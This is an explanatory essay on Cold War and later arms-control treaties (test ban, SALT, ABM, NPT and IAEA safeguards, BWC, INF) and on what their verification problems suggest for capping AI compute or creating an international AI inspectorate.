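The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement, and led them to set up a hotline between their capitals. On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would permit no inspections. They replied that they would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The three governments agreed on the text ten days later.

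The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, has five short articles and no provision for verification. Each government would rely on national technical means, its own instruments for detecting distant explosions and debris. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. In the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, the treaty banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions as well as weapon tests. The official reason, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, was that the two were difficult to tell apart "without additional controls".

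The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, Kennedy had to accept their conditions on continued testing. The yearly counts in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* add up to 570 tests by the two superpowers through the end of 1963 and another 1,177, all underground, before they stopped in the early 1990s. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

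The treaty did a great deal for public health. Burr and Montford cite an American government study which tentatively found that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty did very little to slow weapons development, and they argue that it even aided development by making underground testing routine. Its limited scope also made it easier to keep. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) documents a "gentlemen's agreement" between the superpowers not to accuse each other in public when some underground tests leaked radioactive debris.

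Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The Air Force office whose earthquake estimates had been too high kept its work so highly classified that the error took several years to come to light. In 1962 the Soviet Union had said that national technical means would be enough to verify a complete ban. If American officials had known how good those means would soon be, they might have been able to accept such a ban. The Joint Chiefs would still have objected, because they thought testing was essential to American superiority.

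Governments finally negotiated a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The dispute about decoupling continues. In September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly conducting decoupled tests. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

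### Why SALT I counted launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. By then satellites could photograph missile silos, which take a long time to dig, and submarines in their shipyards. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The negotiators wanted an agreement they could check without entering each other's territory, so they counted launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the agreements named "national technical means", such as satellites, as the way to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's.

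The Interim Agreement of May 1972, usually called SALT I, froze launchers for five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine launch tubes, if older launchers go | 710 | 950 |
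| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of notes defending the agreement, argues that the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because it had no plans to build more on land, while the Soviets were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The Americans therefore gave up little under the freeze, which stopped the Soviet lead in launchers from growing. The United States was also ahead in warheads, and the agreement left out bombers.

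### How warheads multiplied under the cap

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that share one missile but can strike different targets. A small manoeuvring stage releases them one by one above the atmosphere, on separate paths. SALT I did not limit MIRVs and explicitly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles.

The American limits allowed 1,054 silos and 656 submarine tubes, which hold 1,710 warheads if each missile carries one. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of the land-based missiles would carry three warheads by 1975. That gives 527 × 3 + 527 = 2,108 warheads on land, twice as many as before. Poseidon, the new submarine missile, carried about ten. If 496 tubes hold Poseidons and the other 160 hold missiles that count as one warhead each, the submarines carry 5,120. The total is then 7,228 warheads, more than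 four times the original figure, on the same number of launchers.

The real totals grew in much the same way. Estimates depend on the counting rules, but American strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from roughly 4,000 in 1970 to about 10,000 in 1980. Soviet ones rose from about 2,000 to between 6,000 and 7,500. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet increase made Americans feel more and more vulnerable, and the United States began a large buildup in the late 1970s, mostly in response.

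As Jervis noted, MIRVs also gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has a single warhead, the attacker uses all of its missiles to destroy 500 silos, and the other side has 500 missiles left. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. The balance is therefore less stable, even though neither side has built another launcher. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I as Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1983 that the mismatch between warheads and launchers was the principal cause of instability, and that the only real solution was to get rid of multiple warheads (quoted in *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

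Poor verification was only part of the reason for leaving MIRVs out. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deploying them, but with on-site inspections that the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban producing and deploying them but not testing them, which would have let it catch up. A ban on flight tests alone might have worked, because new warhead systems need testing and each side could track the other's missiles in flight. But the American government wanted MIRVs. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, later called them "a relatively low-cost means for modernizing our strategic missiles", in an essay quoted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016). MIRVs would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet first strike, and Congress was unwilling to pay for more missiles.

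*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the American decisions, concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race". That may overstate the agreement's effect, since the United States had begun deploying MIRVs two years before signing it. But once launchers were limited, putting more warheads on each was the obvious way to expand an arsenal.

SALT II, signed in 1979, addressed part of the problem. It limited launchers for MIRVed missiles and counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads ever tested on its type. Each side could observe those tests from a distance, so the rule capped warheads even though satellites could not count them directly. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

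### Limiting defence to limit offence

Laird also justified MIRVs as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on the same day as SALT I, limited those defences. Suppose a government believes it must be able to land 200 warheads in retaliation to deter an attack. If its rival has 100 interceptors, and each might stop one warhead, the government needs 300 warheads. If the rival builds 1,000 interceptors, it needs 1,200. Planners on each side also tend to assume the worst. The attacker prepares for interceptors that work perfectly, while the defender dares not rely on them, so both spend more without becoming safer.

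With a low limit on interceptors, each side can work out how many warheads will be enough. The limit also keeps both populations exposed, which strategic stability requires. *Future Forces and Future Policies*, a defence of the 1972 agreements, called trying to protect populations "not simply wasteful but counterproductive".

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences. It first allowed each side two sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one, with at most 100 interceptors. It also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The treaty restricted large radars because any nationwide defence would need them. They take years to build in plain view, so the other side would have long warning if a country was preparing to break out of the treaty. The two governments discussed doubts about compliance in a joint body, the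 Standing Consultative Commission.

Unlike SALT I, the ABM Treaty dealt with quality as well as numbers. Neither side could test air defences against long-range missiles or give them that role. If new technology produced defences "based on other physical principles", the two sides would discuss how to limit them (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of*). These rules relied on the need to test a missile defence before trusting it, and on other countries being able to observe many of the tests. But after Ronald Reagan announced a plan in the 1980s to defend the whole United States, the two sides argued about what the treaty allowed in space.

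The ABM Treaty removed one of the main arguments for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them for other reasons. Removing one of a rival's reasons to arm helps only if the remaining reasons are not enough on their own.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Bush administration argued that the treaty was made for a rivalry with the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and that it prevented the United States from defending itself against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Such a small defence could not stop Russia's thousands of warheads. The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, so the withdrawal did not violate it.

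Critics replied that Russia had to plan for the defence the United States might build later. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

Neither side's predictions were entirely right. No race to build more weapons followed, and in May 2002 the two presidents had already agreed to cut their deployed warheads by about two thirds. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the treaty would have allowed at the one permitted site, but they protected the whole country, which the treaty forbade. Russia mostly responded by developing new kinds of weapon. The critics therefore have the better argument about the treaty's long-term value, although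 Putin had other reasons to want new weapons and to blame Washington for them. American plans for a much larger defence have since made the question more pressing.

### The same problem with a limit on compute

A cap on the compute used to train AI would face a harder version of the MIRV problem. Large data centres, like silos, are expensive and hard to hide, but what developers get out of them depends on algorithms, which satellites cannot see. Suppose a treaty caps the compute used in any training run, and better methods each year double what developers can achieve with the same amount. After five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 32 times as much compute at the start.

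A missile can lift only so many warheads, which limited how far MIRVs could go. Nobody knows of a similar limit for algorithms. The limits on weapon quality in SALT II and the ABM Treaty would also be difficult to copy, because they depended on tests in the open. A company can test a better training method inside an ordinary data centre, where it looks from outside like any other work. If a cap stopped developers from building bigger systems, they would have more reason to put their best researchers on efficiency, much as the superpowers turned to warheads.

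A compute cap might slow improvements in quality better than a launcher cap, if it limited total compute rather than the largest run. AI researchers need compute to test new methods, whereas weapons designers could invent MIRVs without more silos. How much the cap would slow improvements depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work at a larger scale. Governments could also lower the cap as methods improved, though they would need a fairly good estimate of how fast that was happening in secret research abroad.

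Defenders of imperfect caps can reply that slowing a race has value even if the cap does not stop it, and that early agreements teach rivals how to verify later ones. These treaties give only modest support to the first claim. The test ban did not slow testing. SALT I halted the growth in Soviet silos, but even its American defenders admitted that the Soviet Union might have intended to stop there anyway.

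The second claim has more support. After 1972 each superpower had formally accepted that the other would watch it from space, and they could raise suspicions privately in a commission. Later treaties kept the satellites and added inspectors, whom the Soviet Union first admitted to its missile sites under a 1987 treaty. The failed talks on underground testing also led to seismology work that did not have to wait for a treaty. Before 1960 the American government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. An official panel recommended about $18 million, and the government provided it. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations and for much of the research that eventually made it possible to monitor a complete test ban.

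## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention: controlling technology with civilian uses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 are closer precedents for AI than the missile treaties, because both concern technology that power companies, hospitals or drug makers legitimately need. Countries can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot tell that way whether a uranium plant is making fuel for power stations or explosive for bombs. Under the NPT, inspectors therefore go into civilian nuclear plants. The BWC banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors.

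### The bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states

The NPT divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else get them. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised in Article VI to pursue disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons.

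Washington and Moscow wanted the treaty because they feared new nuclear powers for the same reasons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Any of them could start a war that drew in the superpowers, and an ally with its own bomb would depend less on its protector. Moscow worried most about West Germany. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers also gave up little by signing, since the treaty required no immediate cut in either arsenal.

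Historians disagree about why the other countries accepted this. According to Vaynman and Volpe, some emphasise superpower pressure and others emphasise the concessions smaller states won for joining. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

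Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament, and non-nuclear states have long complained about this. The nuclear states can point out that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Critics reply that most of the cuts removed a Cold War surplus, and that all five countries are modernising what remains. The non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely instead of making its renewal depend on disarmament.

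Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The NPT helped keep the number down, as did American promises to defend allies and the expense of building a bomb.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA's inspection system, called safeguards, begins with a declaration. A non-nuclear state lists its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant, if possible before any material arrives. Inspectors compare the design with the building and work out the routes someone could use to remove material.

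The next step is accounting. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically takes stock. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock, gives the "material unaccounted for". This figure is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors take their own measurements and judge whether these causes could explain the gap.

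Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspections. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and a camera above a storage pond records what moves. They help defeat tricks listed in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for waste. The "conversion time" is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

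| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

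Suppose a country wants the plutonium in spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor. The fuel comes in assemblies, bundles of rods about four metres long. Each typically contains about 5 kg of plutonium when it leaves the reactor, so the country needs two for a bomb. Workers have to move the assemblies under water or in a heavy shielded cask to avoid a lethal dose of radiation. Inspectors have a list of all the assemblies and a camera on the storage pond. If the country blocks the camera's view and replaces the two assemblies with dummies, the inspectors should discover the theft on their next visit, traditionally within three months. By then a slow country would just be finishing the bomb parts, and a fast one might have finished them two months earlier. Timely detection therefore depends on the camera as well as the inspectors' visits, and even a timely warning may leave other governments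 little time to respond.

Inspection becomes much harder if the fuel goes to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it to extract the plutonium. Inspectors there have to measure liquids and powders instead of counting objects. If the plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, a loss of 8 kg (one significant quantity) would go unnoticed. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the missing amount would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kg (33 significant quantities). Monthly accounts with the same percentage error would reduce this to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. Large reprocessing plants therefore need continuous monitoring, and some experts doubt that even this is enough.

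The five nuclear states are exempt from most of this. They have made voluntary offers that let the IAEA choose sites to inspect from a list each government draws up. The agency has never been responsible for limiting their arsenals.

### What Iraq hid and North Korea could not

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked only the material Iraq had declared, and it was always there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit. In 1990 Iraq had also started a crash effort to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel before the inspectors could notice, but the war interrupted it.

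In North Korea the inspectors did detect the deception. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples from the plant indicated that the government had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste sites. When the IAEA asked to visit the sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, which members may do on three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but could not agree on a response that worked.

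The discoveries of the early 1990s led the IAEA to draft the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. The older agreements mainly let inspectors check that what a government declared was correct, while the protocol helps them judge whether the government left anything out. Governments that accept it must also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

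The protocol is voluntary. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had also brought the protocol into force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. These results are modest, given that governments have been improving the system since the 1950s and the physics of nuclear material mostly makes inspection easier.

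### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, in New York, ended on 22 May without an agreed document. It was the third conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

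This time the main dispute was about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected that sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

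The draft had already lost most of its content on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments. The deletions included references to a successor to New START, a halt in producing bomb material and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, as well as a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to this resistance as well as the Iran war.

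The failure did not change any member's legal obligations. The attacks on Iran may do the treaty more harm, because other governments could conclude that accepting inspectors will not protect them from being bombed. The American delegation responded that Iran had denied the IAEA access and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

### The convention without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unreliable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and a worldwide ban might keep a cheap means of mass killing away from others. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification. Whether a laboratory is breaking the rules therefore depends largely on its purpose.

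The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and American and British officials doubted that inspections could work. A researcher can legally keep a dangerous strain to develop a vaccine, then grow it for weapons in an ordinary fermenter and destroy the evidence within hours. Biology has no equivalent of the significant quantity of nuclear material, because a few cells can multiply into tonnes. The Western governments decided that a ban without inspections was better than none, partly because they had already given up their own biological weapons. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

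Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Its scientists worked on strains of plague and anthrax that would resist antibiotics, and its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

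Outsiders had one strong hint of the programme in 1979, when an accident at a military laboratory released anthrax spores over the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible. Independent researchers did not map the victims until the 1990s, when they found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything. The following year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

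Alibek also said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in late 1991 and found them disused. The United States had kept its promise for two decades without convincing him. Inspections might not have caught Biopreparat, but they could have weakened one of the arguments for it by showing that the Americans were complying.

Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to add some verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received occasional visits and faced an investigation if another member accused them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it was too weak to catch cheating but would expose American biological defence work and drug companies' secrets. Both objections can be true at once, and Coe and Vaynman expect no deal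 when they are.

Supporters of the protocol, including European governments, argued that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily someone could do it unnoticed. The project supported the American view that detection was difficult, but it also let critics argue that Washington opposed visits partly to keep such projects secret.

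### When dual-use technology defeats arms control

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology explain much of the difference between such cases. The first, distinguishability, is how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much harm a state risks by letting inspectors look. Nuclear technology is hard to sort into civilian and military, but it has few uses and tends to be kept separate from other technology, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft.

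| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell civilian from military** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell civilian from military** | Agreements possible with close inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology after 1953 |

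The evidence covers 24 technologies, some of which moved from one category to another. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads, so the Americans could stop asking for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978 and 1979. The Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that inspections close enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about American military systems.

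The BWC is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they consider it flawed because nobody can verify it. They say that small specialised units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that the related civilian industries reach throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as manageable and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone, which is debatable. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and the chemical industry accepted them after pressing for limits to protect trade secrets. The attitudes of industry and Washington may therefore have mattered as much as the technology.

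They predict that the obstacles will be insurmountable for AI. The difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and inspectors who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. They instead suggest rules about behaviour, which other states can observe. Under such rules, however, a victim could respond only after the damage was done.

This prediction goes beyond their data. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, so none of the 24 cases closely resembles general-purpose AI. They also note that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies, which may not be true of AI if both sides come to fear it. Distinguishability can also change, as it did for rockets. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, argues that developers should design permitted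 AI systems to be easier to tell from restricted ones.

### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international inspectorate for any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the idea at a summit in 2026 and added that the body would have to respond rapidly to change (quoted in Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

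Supporters hope such an agency would set safety standards, inspect the most advanced developers and give each country some assurance about the others. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman argues that rivals have governed dangerous technologies together before. The IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy even while the superpowers were building up their arsenals.

Critics object that software, unlike fissile material, can be copied. Nuclear accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the stock is 8 kg short, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet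 offer evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

The usual reply is to track chips instead of software. Baker, also covered in Hatz's review, thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods early enough. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's tools might apply to AI. However, chips do not emit radiation that would help inspectors find hidden ones, and counting chips cannot contain a model that has already leaked.

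An AI agency would also need its own version of the significant quantity. The IAEA can use the same 8 kg year after year because physics sets a rough minimum for a bomb, but a threshold for computing power would go out of date as methods improved. A developer might also convert a civilian model to military use in days, so inspections every three months would be far too late. The agency would have to monitor developers almost continuously or control which models anyone could build.

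The leading role of private companies in AI is a weaker objection, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations under agreements that require the state to make its companies comply. Commercial secrecy is a greater difficulty. AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect as the drug companies that worried about the biological protocol, and the inspectors would probably have to come from the small group of people able to use those secrets.

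Governments also disagree about the danger, and no event like Hiroshima has united them. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). Supporters of an agency can answer that the IAEA began with modest powers and gained stronger ones after each failure, but that took four decades, and AI is developing much faster.

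Even good inspectors cannot decide what happens to a country that breaks the rules. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that most governments agreed on the main facts about Iran but still disagreed about what to do. They also disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder to establish than the amount of uranium in storage.

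Altman's Cold War example is weaker than it seems. The superpowers supported the IAEA because it inspected other countries and not their own arsenals. An agency meant to restrain the United States and China would have to inspect the two countries that lead in AI. The later missile treaties are better precedents for this, because they had Americans and Russians inspect each other.

The NPT is a better model for stopping dangerous AI from spreading beyond the countries that already have it. The United States and China could share that interest while competing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1968. Hatz's review also describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+" that would limit the number of countries with advanced AI, set rules for its use and share the benefits with everyone else. Because Article VI set no dates or numbers for disarmament, countries asked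 to join would probably want the leading AI countries' commitments to include both.

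## INF, START and New START: cuts checked by inspectors

SALT limited launchers but let the number of warheads grow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first agreement to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, and the first to send American and Soviet inspectors to each other's missile bases. Two later treaties, START I and New START, cut long-range weapons and used similar inspections to check the cuts.

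### Gorbachev changes the Soviet position

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) explains that NATO responded in 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to accept new American missiles in Europe and support talks to limit such missiles. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give them up entirely. The Soviet Union would not trade missiles it already had for missiles the Americans had not yet deployed, and it left the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983. These included the Pershing II, which could strike the western Soviet Union within minutes.

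Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and he was less afraid of foreign inspectors than earlier Soviet leaders. In 1986 his government agreed to let inspectors check large military exercises in Europe. But he still insisted on settling intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence in a single deal. His summit with Reagan in Reykjavik that October failed because Reagan would not restrict his missile defence plan.

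Gorbachev separated the issues in February 1987. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for this mainly because of American politics. A scandal had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought that only a major initiative would draw the administration into serious talks before its term ended. The Politburo met the next day. Its record of the meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), shows that Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan four decades earlier, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package.

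In April Gorbachev offered to include shorter-range missiles as well. He gave up the new SS-23, although Soviet officials said its range was only 400 km, below the treaty's eventual threshold of 500 km. Many officers resented this, but the armed forces supported the treaty because it would remove the Pershing IIs.

The United States had proposed inspections at "any time and place", and was surprised when the Soviet Union accepted. American officials then scaled back their own demands, saying that a worldwide ban needed less inspection, but intelligence agencies and weapons makers also disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors going wherever they chose. The United States faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe even though it was the more open society.

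### Why a ban was easier to check than a ceiling

At Reykjavik the two leaders had discussed keeping 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles outside Europe. By July 1987 Gorbachev had agreed to scrap the missiles everywhere, which made the treaty much easier to verify.

If a treaty limits the number of missiles, an inspector who sees one learns little, because it may be one of those permitted. To prove a violation, inspectors have to count the whole force at about the same time, even if the missiles are mobile. If the treaty bans the missiles altogether, finding one is enough to prove a violation. Suppose a country hides 20 missiles, and its rival has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each one in a given year. The rival then has a 64 per cent chance of spotting at least one. If the treaty allowed 100 missiles, the rival would still have to show that the one it spotted was not among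 them.

A ceiling also leaves factories, training and test flights legal, which would help a country maintain a secret force. A ban requires all three to stop, so hidden missiles gradually become less reliable. A well-hidden missile is no easier to find under a ban, but a few would have mattered little while each side still had thousands of long-range warheads.

### Inspectors at bases and factory gates

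By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how they dealt with the question of who gives up what first, which had troubled the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy, so the treaty set the same intermediate ceiling for both sides instead of requiring equal cuts. After 29 months, each side was limited to deployed launchers for 171 warheads on its longer-range INF missiles. For the Soviet Union, that meant 57 SS-20s with three warheads each.

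Verification began with the governments exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and support equipment, with locations, which they updated every six months. They also had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report each movement between sites within 48 hours of completing it.

In July and August 1988, inspectors made "baseline" visits to check the lists against what was at the sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in 60 days, Soviet teams made 31 inspections, and together they recorded 7,681 items. One American team also weighed and measured a randomly chosen missile of each Soviet type, which gave later inspectors a standard to compare against.

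Inspectors then watched crews blow up, burn, crush or cut apart the missiles. The Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads. The two countries removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems beforehand and could keep them, because the treaty only required destroying the missiles and their equipment.

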